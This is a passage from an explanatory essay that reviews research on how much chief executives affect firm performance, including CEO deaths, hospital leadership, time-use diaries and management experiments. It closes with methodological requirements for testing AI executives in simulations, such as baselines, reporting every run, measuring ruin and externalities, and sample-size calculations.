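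American studies have found smaller effects. *Managers Who Lack Style*, a study of 8,615 companies between 1990 and 2007 by the economists Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, found no significant abnormal change in profitability, investment, borrowing or growth after chief executives left because of death, ill health or, in some tests, ordinary retirement (summary posted by Small, 2011).

A chief executive's sudden death can move a company's share price sharply in either direction, even though the average effect is close to zero. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) collected 449 deaths of chief executives in office at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012, of which 152 were sudden. In the four trading days around the news of a sudden death, share prices fell by an average of 1.0% relative to the whole market, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But a tenth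 of the companies lost at least 13% and another tenth gained at least 11%, compared with about 6% in each direction over an ordinary period of the same length.

Share prices fell by an average of 3.4% when a chief executive under 59 died and rose by 4.4% when one over 65 died. They fell by 5.9% after the deaths of young founders and rose by 7.0% after the deaths of old ones. A rise means investors thought the company would be better off with somebody else. If boards always employed the best available person for fair pay, no death could raise a company's value. Jenter and colleagues think many old founders and long-serving executives had become too powerful to remove.

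In discussing older studies, Bennedsen and colleagues noted that a founder's death may lead to the sale of the company. If the share price rises after a founder dies, shareholders may therefore be expecting a takeover bid rather than better management.

Investors can also be wrong about executives, so Jenter and colleagues checked how the companies performed afterwards. Return on assets fell by only 0.1 percentage points on average after a sudden death, but the changes varied unusually widely between companies. Profitability tended to fall where the share price had fallen most and to improve where it had risen most. Over three years, the failure rate among the third of companies with the worst price reactions was 8.5 percentage points higher than among similar companies, while for the third with the best reactions it was 5.7 points lower. Each third contains only about 50 companies, so these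 differences amount to roughly four extra failures in one group and three fewer in the other.

The sample also consists largely of small companies. Half had assets of less than $92 million, and share prices fell by nearly 7% in the smallest third but rose slightly in the largest. This is consistent with Berry and Fowler's failure to find an effect on profitability at large companies. *Shareholder perceptions of the changing impact of CEOs*, by Quigley, Crossland and Campbell, found that investors' reactions to the unexpected deaths of chief executives grew steadily between 1950 and 2009. This fits the rise in the estimated CEO effect over the same period, although both could partly reflect a growing belief in the importance of chief executives.

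### When the board makes the change

Dismissals are far more common than deaths in office but much harder to interpret. If bad luck cuts a company's usual 8% return to 2% and the board dismisses the chief executive, the successor will seem to add six points when luck returns to normal. Boards also tend to change other things at the same time, such as the strategy or the rest of the management team. Jenter and colleagues point out that this makes it difficult to credit the new executive with the large changes researchers have found after executives leave.

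Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, compared departures that boards chose with those they did not. After departures caused by death or other outside events, company policies changed no more than usual. After departures the board chose, policies changed more than usual, particularly when the company had a larger pool of candidates. As with the managers in Bertrand and Schoar's study, boards may have picked people to carry out changes the boards already wanted. The executive's habits may still affect the company in that case, but the board deserves part of the credit or blame for selecting someone with those habits.

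A cleaner test is to look at companies that lost executives for reasons unrelated to performance, as when companies in Nazi Germany had to force out their Jewish executives. Jenter and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, who found that share prices, dividends and return on assets fell at these companies. Persecution may have harmed the companies in other ways too, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that boards can always find an equally good replacement.

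### Changing the head of a hospital

Public hospitals let researchers measure an executive's results by more than profit. In *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (2019), Janke, Propper and Sadun studied English hospitals from 2000 to 2014, using Bertrand and Schoar's method of following executives from one organisation to the next. The hospitals had an average of 4,500 employees. Of the 469 chief executives in the data, 95 had run two hospitals for at least two years each.

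Janke and colleagues found statistically significant differences between hospital chief executives for every group of outcomes. But the effects were also significant each of the 100 times they assigned the executives' terms to random hospitals, and these random assignments generally explained about as much of the variation in outcomes as the real ones.

| Outcome | Variance explained, real executives | Variance explained, random executives | Carry-over to second hospital |
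|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing and technology | 2.8% | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| Admissions, waiting times and similar | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.20 |
| Deaths, infections and readmissions | 1.7% | 2.0% | −0.04 |
| Staff satisfaction | 5.3% | 7.0% | −0.07 |
| Financial surplus | 19.5% | 13.8% | −0.05 |

The last column shows how much of an unusually good or bad result at an executive's first hospital reappeared at the second. A value of 1 would mean all of it did. Only the 0.20 for admissions and waiting times comes close to statistical significance, and part of that change may have begun before the executive arrived. Executives' pay carried over more reliably, at 0.28. Boards evidently thought some executives were better than others, but the hospitals' results gave little support for this.

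Allowing for a normal margin of error, the carry-over for deaths, infections and readmissions could be at most about 0.16, so it is unlikely that much of a hospital's medical performance moved with its chief executive. The carry-over for the financial surplus could be as high as about 0.5, so the study doesn't establish whether some executives were consistently better with money.

Janke and colleagues also compared hospitals that changed their chief executive with similar hospitals that did not. The change brought no improvement, and staff satisfaction fell. Better executives could have looked ineffective if they had gone to the worst hospitals, but this did not seem to happen. A more plausible explanation is that executives had too little time to improve a hospital, since they typically spent only about three years in a post. Some executives may also have suited particular hospitals. For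 example, those with a clinical background had better medical results at teaching hospitals, but the study tested so many combinations that a few such patterns would appear by chance.

All these hospitals had a chief executive, so the study measures differences between chief executives, not the effect of having one. It therefore does not show that an English hospital could leave the post empty.

Chile's experience shows that changing how executives are chosen can matter even where replacing one with another does not. In 2003 the country passed a law that introduced open competition and better pay for senior public posts. Public hospitals adopted the system at different times, and *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) compares those that had adopted it with those that had not yet done so. The death rate among hospital patients, which had averaged 2.6%, fell by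 about 8% over three years, or about two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

Before the reform, 99% of the chief executives were doctors. The new system replaced many doctors who had no management training with people who had studied management, some of whom were also doctors. Muñoz and Otero found that a change of chief executive did not by itself affect hospitals' performance. Performance also did not improve in the few cases where a hospital reappointed its existing executive under the new system. Most of the gain came from hospitals that recruited better executives, as measured by the executives' results at every hospital they ran.

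Muñoz and Otero note that the English reforms gave executives more freedom and stronger incentives but put no more emphasis on selecting them. The people boards usually consider may differ little from one another but greatly from people boards have never considered. AI executives would also come from outside the usual group, but that is no reason to expect them to be better, because Chile's new executives had to win a competition designed to find good managers.

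### Where executives matter more

In *Profits, Prophets, Coaches, and Kings*, the geographer Jared Diamond uses natural experiments to ask when leaders matter. In an excerpt published as *Do CEOs actually matter?* (Diamond, 2026), he argues that a chief executive's impact depends largely on how much discretion the job allows. Companies that make perfume, toys or films face changing tastes and many competitors, so their chief executives can choose among very different strategies. The head of a public utility has less freedom and may need a regulator's permission to raise prices. Diamond therefore advises ambitious young executives to go into perfume, and to work in the United States, because boards and governments in Europe and Japan limit chief executives more tightly.

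The Danish hospital study broadly supports the link with discretion. Bennedsen and colleagues found that a chief executive's absence had larger effects in growing companies, in industries with highly educated employees, and in family companies and others where power is concentrated. In the 2012 version, absence reduced sales and investment as well as profit in fast-growing settings, but only profit in slow-growing ones, perhaps because the executive's main task there was controlling costs.

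These patterns may have explanations other than discretion. A family company may suffer more because several of its managers are at the executive's bedside. A small company may have no deputy, and a specialised one may struggle to find a successor. Jenter and colleagues cite an Italian study in which executives' deaths hurt companies only where the local labour market offered few replacements. An executive can matter a great deal because nobody else is available, even if the job leaves little room for brilliance.

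Chief executives of English hospitals had formal authority without much discretion. Reforms made them responsible for their hospitals and let boards hire and reward them much as private companies do. But national rules set the pay of nearly everyone else, the government imposed targets, and senior doctors ran much of the work. Janke and colleagues suggest that executives may have concentrated on politically important targets, or that large hospitals are too complex for one person to change in a few years. They contrast their findings with studies of schools and other small public bodies, where the person in charge does seem to make a difference.

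Diamond is less reliable on how much chief executives matter overall. He gives only one estimate, from a study by Alison Mackey, that they account for 29% of the variation in American companies' earnings, which is about twice the highest figure in the range that best fits the evidence on large companies. He adds that without a CEO effect, the job "could be done by tossing coins or rolling dice". This confuses the CEO effect with the presence effect. The two executives at Hollis have a CEO effect of zero, but settling disputes and approving repairs by tossing a coin would soon ruin the company.

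He also argues that most chief executives must be merely competent, because companies soon dismiss the terrible ones and promote the brilliant ones, which would help to explain a small CEO effect. But if companies removed bad executives that quickly, share prices would not rise by 11% or more after a tenth of chief executives' sudden deaths. Some boards apparently keep a chief executive for years after investors would have preferred someone else.

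Discretion also determines how much an evaluator can learn from an executive's results. A brilliant executive and a mediocre one will produce similar figures at a company where regulators set the prices and the board approves every large purchase. If a board gives an AI executive equally narrow limits, a steady year will mostly reflect those limits and will be weak evidence that the AI could do well with more freedom.

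## Which of an executive's tasks make the most difference?

A company's results reflect everything its chief executive does, so neither the CEO effect nor the presence effect shows whether the value came from one well-chosen acquisition or a hundred settled disputes. To separate the tasks, researchers have recorded how executives spend their days, compared their traits, introduced better routines in factories and randomly assigned people to lead teams.

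### Where the hours go

The management researcher Henry Mintzberg followed five chief executives for a week each and published his observations in 1973. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020), a study of more than a thousand executives, reports that Mintzberg's five spent 70–80% of their time communicating.

In *How CEOs Manage Time*, Porter and Nohria (2018) tracked 27 chief executives of large companies around the clock for 13 weeks each. They worked 9.7 hours on an average weekday and had 37 meetings a week, which took up 72% of their working time (Associations Now, 2018). They spent 55% of their meeting time with their own senior managers, 3% with customers and 1% with suppliers (BloombergQuint). All 27 had attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives (Medical Group Management Association), so they may not be typical.

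How much of the job is handling crises is less clear. Fortune (2018) reported that the executives Porter and Nohria studied spent 43% of their time on goals they had set at the start of the quarter and 36% reacting to events. Bandiera and colleagues, who studied mostly smaller companies, found that emergencies took up only 4% of executives' time. Both figures could be right, because executives also react to events that aren't emergencies, such as a late delivery.

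The time an executive spends on a task is a poor measure of its importance. At Marden, the imaginary toy company, choosing the toys takes a few days a year, while at Hollis, the restaurant chain, settling disputes fills every day, but only Marden's profit depended on who had the job. A diary can show which work would pile up if the executive were away, but not which work a better executive would do better.

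Executives also choose many of their own appointments. VoxEU's *How do CEOs spend their time?*, on the diaries of 94 Italian chief executives, raises the question of whether they use their time for the company's benefit or their own. For example, an executive may attend many conferences because he or she enjoys them.

### Coordinators and hands-on managers

Bandiera and colleagues studied 1,114 manufacturing companies in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States to find out whether the way executives spend their time is related to how well their companies do. For one week per company, they phoned the chief executive or a personal assistant every morning to ask about the day's plans and every evening to ask what had happened. They recorded each activity's type and length, whether it was planned, how many people took part and which parts of the business they came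 from.

These details formed 4,253 different combinations, far too many for a direct comparison. The researchers therefore used latent Dirichlet allocation, an algorithm that usually sorts texts by topic. Given thousands of news articles, it might notice that "goal" and "referee" often occur together, as do "senate" and "vote", and then estimate how much of each article belongs to each topic. Here the diaries took the place of articles, and activities took the place of words. The algorithm looked for two patterns of behaviour and treated each executive as a mixture of them:

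probability of activity *a* = (1 − *θ*) × *β*₀(*a*) + *θ* × *β*₁(*a*).

*β*₀(*a*) and *β*₁(*a*) are the probabilities of activity *a* under each pure pattern, and *θ* is the executive's score, from 0 to 1. An executive with a score of 0.25 draws a quarter of her activities from the second pattern. The algorithm did not use data on sales or profits, so it could not have chosen the patterns to fit them.

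In the first pattern, executives visited factories and met production staff and suppliers, usually one at a time. In the second, they spent their time with other top executives, often in meetings with people from several departments. Plant visits were about nine times as likely under the first pattern, and time with other top executives was 34 times as likely under the second. Bandiera and colleagues call executives who mostly follow the first pattern "managers" and those who mostly follow the second "leaders". Most executives were in between, with an average score of 0.36.

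Companies run by leaders sold more with the same number of employees and the same amount of capital. A score one standard deviation higher, or about a third of the scale, was associated with 7% higher sales and, in a smaller sample, about $3,100 more profit per employee.

Large companies and multinationals were more likely to have leaders, but the relationship between leaders and productivity remained after Bandiera and colleagues allowed for size and ownership. For about 200 companies, they also had accounts from before and after the executive's appointment, which help test whether being productive leads companies to hold more meetings. Companies that went on to appoint a leader had not been improving any faster than the others beforehand. They improved faster only from the third year after the appointment. If this delay is typical, many of the English hospital executives, who usually stayed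 about three years, left just as their work would have begun to show results.

Boards may have hired leaders because they already expected productivity to improve. Bandiera and colleagues think this is unlikely, since boards would have had to foresee the improvement three years ahead, but boards do plan that far ahead. A company that intends to enter five new markets may hire a good coordinator, and the new markets might have raised its productivity under somebody else. The study also can't separate what executives do from what they are like. A shy plant manager who copied a leader's diary might do worse.

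### No single best style

If leaders were simply better executives, companies run by managers should generally be less productive. Instead, they seemed to fall into two groups, one about as productive as the leaders' companies and the other much less so. Bandiera and colleagues think that some companies need a manager and others need a leader, and that some of those needing a leader fail to find one. In simplified form, their model is

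productivity = company's baseline + *Δ* (if the executive's style fits) + noise.

They estimate that about a quarter of the managers were in the wrong company. These mismatches affected 17% of all companies in the sample and lowered productivity there by 41%. Mismatches were much more common in Brazil and India (36% of companies) than in the four richer countries (5%).

These percentages are less convincing than the general finding. The model assumes that every leader is in the right place, so it cannot identify a company that suffered from too many meetings. It also identifies mismatches largely by low productivity, so a factory with worn-out machines and a hands-on boss could count as a mismatch even if no executive could have done better there. But many hands-on executives ran companies as productive as those run by leaders, which is hard to explain if one style is best everywhere. A board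 would have to know what its own company lacks before it could say which of an executive's tasks matter most.

### Better management under the same owners

Some of what looks like an executive's skill may come from the company's routines, such as tracking defects, setting targets and promoting people on merit. Bandiera and colleagues compared executives' scores with an independent survey of these practices at 156 companies. Sales were about 21% higher when practices were one standard deviation better, and about 17% higher when the executive's score was one standard deviation higher, each after controlling for the other. Neither figure accounts for differences in capital, and a company may have good practices because it has a good executive.

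An experiment in India gives much better evidence that the practices themselves matter. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) worked with 17 textile firms. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at all the plants in the experiment. They then spent another four months at a randomly chosen group of plants, helping to introduce practices such as recording defects, maintaining the looms and tracking yarn. Productivity at these plants rose by 17% in the first year, relative to the others.

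The plants gained even though the consultants did not replace the owners. Many owners had not known about the practices or had doubted that the practices would be profitable. An executive who merely knew standard methods and insisted on them could have achieved much of this gain, at least in badly run plants. Well-run companies presumably have less to gain.

Someone still has to maintain such routines. When researchers returned about nine years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted. Managers' departures and directors' lack of time were two of the most common explanations.

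### What boards look for

Researchers have also studied which personal traits go with good results. *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?* (Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen, 2012) used a consulting firm's detailed assessments of 316 candidates for chief executive at companies backed by buyout and venture capital investors. Candidates who scored well on one characteristic tended to score well on most others, which the researchers interpreted as general ability. The next biggest difference was between people strong on execution, such as working fast and holding others to their commitments, and people strong on listening and teamwork. Companies did better under executives with more general ability and stronger execution skills.

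Kaplan and Sorensen later analysed more than 2,600 assessments of candidates for various top jobs and found that companies were more likely to hire those with better interpersonal skills. The two studies suggest that boards may give too much weight to how pleasant a candidate is. However, researchers can observe results only for candidates who got the job. Companies that investors have just bought with borrowed money may also need fast execution more than others do.

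The preference for execution does not necessarily conflict with the success of the leaders in Bandiera and colleagues' study, who spend much of their time coordinating people. An executive can hold large meetings without being a good listener, as when a relentless one fills her week with meetings about missed deadlines.

### Putting people in charge at random

None of these studies randomly assigned leaders to the people they led. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) could do so in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* because they created the teams themselves, in a laboratory experiment with 555 people. Participants first took tests of the skills the group task required. They then worked in teams of three, each with a manager who had to assign the work, watch for bottlenecks and keep the other two motivated. Each manager led four randomly chosen teams.

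The researchers predicted each team's score from the individual skills of its members:

predicted score = *γ*_M × manager's own skill + *γ*_W × workers' skill.

The two *γ* terms measure how much each kind of skill helps. A good manager is one whose teams consistently beat the prediction. Suppose Ana's four teams are predicted to score 50, 55, 48 and 52, and they score 54, 58, 50 and 57. They beat their predictions by 4, 3, 2 and 5 points, so her estimated contribution is the average, 3.5. One unusually helpful worker could explain one good result, but Ana had different workers each time. With only four teams, luck still affects Ana's average a good deal, so the method is better at measuring how much managers differ in general than at ranking two of them.

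A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to lift an average team to about the 59th percentile. Good managers noticed bottlenecks, gave people tasks that suited them and kept them motivated. Noticing bottlenecks and motivating people mattered more than assigning tasks. Managers one standard deviation above average made about half as many monitoring errors as the others.

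In half the teams, the researchers gave the manager's job to whoever wanted it most. These teams scored 0.1 standard deviations lower than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery. The eager managers tended to overestimate their social skills. The best predictors of success were fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and scores on a test of economic decision-making, which measures how well people direct limited attention where it is most useful. Personality, age and gender predicted little.

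Weidmann and colleagues then tested store managers at a large South American grocery chain. A manager one standard deviation better raised a store's yearly sales by about 25%, or $4.1 million, and the decision-making test was again the best predictor of a manager's performance. They estimate that choosing new managers by this test alone would raise sales by 16%. The chain did not move its managers between stores at random, so these figures share some of the weaknesses of Bertrand and Schoar's study of executives who changed companies, but they are consistent with the laboratory results.

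The experiment gives strong evidence that running a small team well makes a difference. It gives only indirect evidence about a chief executive's biggest decisions, such as which business to be in and how to finance it, because store managers don't make those decisions.

### People leading AI agents

Assembling so many human teams is slow and expensive. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replace the human followers. Each of 249 people led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three AI agents. Half of the leaders led the human teams first.

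The teams solved puzzles such as finding the fault in a machine. Each follower had clues that the others lacked, so the leader had to collect these clues and assign probabilities to five possible answers. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for those one standard deviation below. Good leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions but did not use more words.

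The correlation between people's scores with human followers and their scores with AI followers was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. This figure is corrected for luck, which affects both scores and makes the underlying abilities look less closely related than they are. The uncorrected correlation was 0.67, which better indicates how well one actual test score predicts the other. Some of the correlation arises because being good at puzzles helps a leader with both kinds of followers. After controlling for puzzle skill, reasoning and typing speed, the corrected correlation was 0.69 and the uncorrected one was 0.52.

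The correlation means that people who are good at leading AI agents also tend to be good at leading people. Because all the leaders in this experiment were human, it is not evidence that an AI can lead people or AI agents.

The human and AI followers differed somewhat. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with humans but not with AI agents, and some leaders found that strong human followers were better at filtering information. Neither the humans nor the AI agents had much reason to hide anything from the leader, but a divisional head who fears for her budget often does.

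### Can anyone split the job?

Asking which task matters most assumes that the tasks can be separated, which the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu think is often wrong. Their paper *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* argues that AI's effect on a job depends both on which tasks AI can do and on how hard it is to separate a task from the rest. They call jobs whose tasks are hard to separate "messy jobs".

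*The task is not the job*, Garicano's essay in Silicon Continent, gives three reasons why splitting up a job's tasks can cause problems. It may be unclear which task will come up next. Doing one task may make a person better at another. And when two contributors produce a single result, it may be impossible to tell which of them caused a failure. At Hollis, settling a dispute between two branches teaches the chief executive which branch manager is reliable, which helps her choose the next regional head. If an AI settled the disputes and a person made the appointments, somebody would have to pass this knowledge on to that person.

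Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026) gives the example of an engineering chief at a factory. Even if AI could do most of the chief's individual tasks, it could not walk the floor and persuade a manager to redesign a production process.

Garicano makes a separate argument about authority. When marketing and engineering want the same money, somebody has to decide between them. People accept such decisions more readily from someone who will bear the consequences, and they confide in someone they trust. He concedes that AI could in principle acquire this standing, but he thinks it would need legal institutions that do not yet exist. This is mainly an objection to the office claim, but it also affects the results claim, because an executive nobody confides in will make worse decisions.

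Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, go further and treat the chief executive's job as "an indivisible bundle of tasks that cannot be automated". This is an assumption of their mathematical model, not a finding, and they later relax it by letting an AI find business deals by itself.

The cost of splitting a job between AI and people can also favour AI, which seems to be the best reply to the messy-job argument. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps and lets a company automate several neighbouring steps as one "chain". Suppose that deciding on a factory's budget takes three steps: analysing the accounts, hearing out the factory manager and choosing the amount. A person does each step at a cost of 4. An AI does the first and last for 1 each, but its conversation with the manager costs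 7, because it misses things that somebody must later put right. Every hand-off between AI and person costs 4. Giving the AI all three steps therefore costs 9, compared with 12 if a person does them all and 14 if a person does only the conversation.

| Who does the three steps | Cost of the steps | Cost of hand-offs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, person, person | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| AI, person, AI | 6 | 8 | 14 |
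| AI, AI, AI | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The company gives the AI all three steps, even though a person is better at the conversation. If the AI's conversation cost more than 10, the person would keep the whole job. When hand-offs are expensive, the company therefore has a reason to keep the human executive until the AI becomes tolerable at its worst task, and then has a reason to replace her completely.

Garicano's idea of an "autonomy threshold" is compatible with this. In a July 2026 talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he described it as the level of ability at which AI can complete the work alone, and said messier jobs have higher thresholds. A high threshold can still be crossed. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Joshua Gans, adds that companies can redraw jobs after automating part of them and may adopt AI tools as a package instead of one at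 a time. His *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) also shows that bundling tasks can save a top job while eliminating a less expert one below it.

The reply works only if the AI can do every step at an acceptable cost. If the factory manager refuses to speak openly to an AI, or the law requires a human signature, the company must either pay to hand that step to a person or leave the whole job with one. An AI's average ability across an executive's tasks may therefore matter less than its ability at the task it does worst. This is still theory, illustrated with radiologists, accountants and travel agents. Nobody has measured what it costs to split a chief executive's job.

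### The evidence for each task

The ratings below show how strong the evidence is, not how large the effect is. Routine coordination has the best evidence because researchers can repeat it with many teams. A company makes few decisions about its strategy or its largest investments, and their results take years to appear. These decisions could still matter more than everything else an executive does, as they do at Marden.

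| Task | Evidence that it affects results | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating capital | Bertrand and Schoar's managers seemed to take habits of borrowing and buying companies with them, but later checks weakened this finding. Skill at directing scarce attention predicts store sales in the study by Weidmann and colleagues. | Weak |
| Choosing people | Good managers in the laboratory matched workers to suitable tasks. Chilean hospitals improved after recruiting better executives, though a public competition selected those executives. | Moderate for selection in general, weak for a chief executive's own choices |
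| Coordinating | Randomly assigned managers who monitored and motivated well got more from their teams. Better routines raised productivity in Indian textile plants. Bandiera and colleagues link coordinating executives to higher productivity. | Strong for small teams and plants, moderate for chief executives |
| Setting direction | Danish executives' absences did more harm in growing companies, and productivity rose only from the third year after a coordinating executive arrived. Neither result isolates strategy from the rest of the job. | Weak |
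| Negotiating and representing | Diaries show that executives spend little of their meeting time with customers and suppliers, but time is not a measure of results. | Very weak |
| Handling crises | The CEO effect on accounting results fell during the 2007–2009 financial crisis. That concerns differences between executives, not the value of having one in a crisis. | Very weak |

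## What must a test of an AI executive measure?

Research on human executives does not show how well an AI would do the job. Two mistaken inferences from the CEO effect make it seem as if it does.

### Two tempting inferences

A small CEO effect shows only that the people who hold the job get similar results, not that the job is easy to automate. They could all be good at something difficult. An airline's safety record probably depends little on which of its captains is flying, even though flying the plane takes skill that most passengers lack. Hollis, the imaginary restaurant chain, has a CEO effect of zero but still loses $0.7 million when its chief executive misses a month. A large CEO effect wouldn't show that the job is hard to automate either. Marden's profit depends heavily on who picks the toys, but a program that forecasts toy sales might pick them better than either of its executives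 did.

A small CEO effect does not cap what an AI could add or destroy, because it describes only the people whom boards selected. Suppose that the ability to run a company follows a bell curve in the whole population, and that boards choose only from the top tenth. The variance of ability among chief executives is then just 17% of the population's, and the average person is more than four of the executives' standard deviations below the average executive. If one of those standard deviations corresponds to 3.7 percentage points of return on assets, as in Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model, a company's annual return would be about 16 points lower under the average person than under the average executive. Studies of sitting chief executives could not reveal this difference, because their data include nobody of average ability.

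Real boards choose less accurately, so the true gap is probably smaller. But the data omits some of the quickest failures, because Quigley and Graffin removed executives who served only one year. An AI executive's discretion and the company's circumstances, not the CEO effect, limit how much value the AI can add or destroy.

Someone therefore has to test the AI itself. The research on people suggests six requirements:

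1. State the replacement baseline before the test starts.
2. Repeat the trial, with different random events.
3. Report every run.
4. Count failures separately from averages.
5. Measure what happens to rivals, customers, workers and creditors.
6. Continue until the decisions have had their consequences.

### Better than whom?

The replacement baseline is the person, rule or policy that would run the company otherwise. Suppose an AI runs Marden for several years and profit averages $10 million, which is $2 million more than under Marden's first executive and $2 million less than under the second. If a fixed rule, such as bringing back last year's best sellers, would have earned $9 million, the AI's judgement added $1 million.

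A board thinking of replacing its chief executive should compare the AI with that executive, while a board with a vacancy should compare it with a typical successor. Comparing the AI with a fixed rule shows whether it does better than a page of instructions. Comparing it with taking no action, which means leaving prices, budgets and orders as they are, shows whether its decisions are better than none. An AI could easily do better than no action and still be much worse than the people it might replace.

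The human executive used as the baseline also needs the same information, authority and help as the AI. If a manager rejects the AI's worst proposals, a manager should do the same for the human.

Simulations tend to use rules as baselines because rules take little compute. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) compared how AI systems and a rule ran a simulated software startup. The rule fixes prices and adjusts capacity to recent use. They tried many versions of it and reported the best one. That version is a demanding baseline, but the comparison may be unfair if the rule had practice runs that the AI systems did not.

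*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a simulated market with eight competing companies, used both a fixed rule and no action as baselines. If an AI looks good against one and bad against the other, the result depends largely on the choice of baseline. Neither baseline shows whether the AI could replace a person. To find that out, researchers need people to play the same simulation. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), which tests AI on decisions about moving resources around a company, lists a comparison with business students or practising executives as future work.

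### Every run, including the bad ones

Repeating a simulation averages out two kinds of luck. The same AI may decide differently in two runs with the same seed, and different seeds produce different markets. Chen and colleagues ran each AI model three times on a single seed, which helps to show how consistent a model is, but not whether it merely suited that market. Yan and colleagues used three seeds and repeated one of them, which covers both kinds of luck, but with few runs.

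Running the AI and the baseline on the same seed also removes some noise, because both face the same recessions and shortages. If their results have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference between them falls by 80%, so the test needs only a fifth as many runs. The benefit shrinks when the two companies diverge so much that a shortage ruins one and barely affects the other.

Ranking AI systems by their best run favors inconsistent ones, but a board gets only one run and can't choose which. An AI that goes bankrupt in two-thirds of its runs still has a 70% chance of surviving at least one of three. The best result also tends to improve with more runs. If results follow a bell curve, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten averages 1.54. In CEO-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the second-highest best result but went bankrupt in its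 other two runs. Chen and colleagues did publish all three results.

### Why ruin needs its own column

Even when researchers report every run, the average can hide large losses. Suppose an AI takes risks that raise a company's value by 50% in a good year and cut it by 40% in a bad one, and good and bad years are equally likely. The value grows by 5% a year on average, so the average over many runs is up 63% after ten years. But a company with five good years and five bad ones has lost 41% of its value. A few runs with very large gains pull up the average, and the owner of a single company is unlikely to get one of them.

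Bankruptcy can also inflate a reckless executive's score. If a simulation gives every bankrupt company a score of zero, an AI that fails owing $10 million scores the same as one that fails owing $10. The AI's score then includes the gains from gambles that succeed but leaves out the losses that creditors would bear when gambles fail.

A few runs are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. An AI that goes bankrupt in 63% of runs would still survive three in a row 5% of the time, so three runs without a bankruptcy can't rule out a rate that high at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 independent runs without a bankruptcy.

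Research on human executives has often excluded extreme results. When Quigley and Graffin dropped the highest and lowest 1% of returns, the variance of returns fell from 188 to 58, so 2% of the company-years had produced more than two-thirds of the variance. Trimming is reasonable for estimating differences between ordinary executives, since a few extreme years could otherwise dominate the estimate, but those years may be the most important ones in a test of an AI executive.

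### Gains at other people's expense

An executive can raise profit by making a better product or by taking customers from a rival who makes an equally good one. Return on assets rises in both cases. If chief executives mostly took business from each other, the CEO effect could be large even if the industry gained little from having better executives.

Such side effects, or externalities, are hard to measure in a real market but fairly easy in a simulated one. Yan and colleagues ran the same market twice, once with an AI in charge of one company and once with the fixed rule in its place. The other seven companies kept the same AI executives, who could react to what happened. The effect on the whole market is then

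market difference = AI company's difference + sum of the seven rivals' differences.

When GPT-5.6 Sol ran a company, that company did about $132,000 better than under the rule, but its rivals together did about $221,000 worse, so the eight companies combined did about $90,000 worse.

A loss to rivals isn't always harmful. If Sol won customers by charging less, those customers gained, but the total above leaves them out because it adds up only companies' results. A test should therefore report the effects on the company, its rivals and its customers separately. It should do the same for workers and creditors, since an AI could raise profit by closing a factory or paying the company's bills late.

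If a company gains from an AI executive by taking rivals' customers, that gain may also disappear once every rival buys the same AI, because the companies can't all take customers from each other.

### How many companies would it take?

Returns at real companies vary so much that a convincing trial would have to be large. Suppose researchers randomly assign AI executives to one group of companies and human successors to another, then compare the groups' average return on assets after *T* years. In Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model, returns have a variance of 13.7 between executives and 32.0 from year to year. Assume that the researchers know what each company would earn under an average executive, that the years are independent, and that AI executives vary as much across companies as human ones.

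Averaging over *T* years divides the variance of the yearly noise by *T*, but it doesn't reduce the differences between executives. The variance of each company's average is therefore 13.7 + 32.0/*T*. With *n* companies in each group, the difference between the two group averages has a variance of 2 × (13.7 + 32.0/*T*)/*n*.

A common standard is a 5% two-sided test with 80% power. If AI and human executives were equally good, such a test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. If they really differed by *d* percentage points, it would detect this 80% of the time. For a bell curve, *d* must then be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the standard deviation of the measured difference. Solving for *n* gives

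*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (13.7 + 32.0/*T*)/*d*².

| True difference in return on assets | Length of trial | Companies per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 year | about 717 |
| 1 point | 5 years | about 315 |
| 1 point | No limit | about 215 |
| 3.7 points | 5 years | about 23 |

A one-point difference in return is more than a fifth of the sample's average return, so an owner would care a great deal about it, but detecting it would take a total of 630 companies over five years. An investor who owns dozens of small businesses could perhaps put 23 companies in each group, but a test of that size could detect only a difference as large as the one between an average executive and one a standard deviation better.

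These numbers are optimistic. If the researchers estimated each company's normal return from the five years before the trial and subtracted it, the number would double, because returns in those years also reflect a different executive and additional luck. Including the extreme returns that Quigley and Graffin dropped would raise 315 to about 1,000, if both kinds of variance grew by the same proportion.

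Luck may also carry over from year to year. If 70% of each year's luck lasts into the next, a five-year average keeps 62% of the variance of one year's luck instead of 20%, and the 315 rises to about 525. The 13.7 probably includes some lasting luck already, so the right number may be between 315 and 525.

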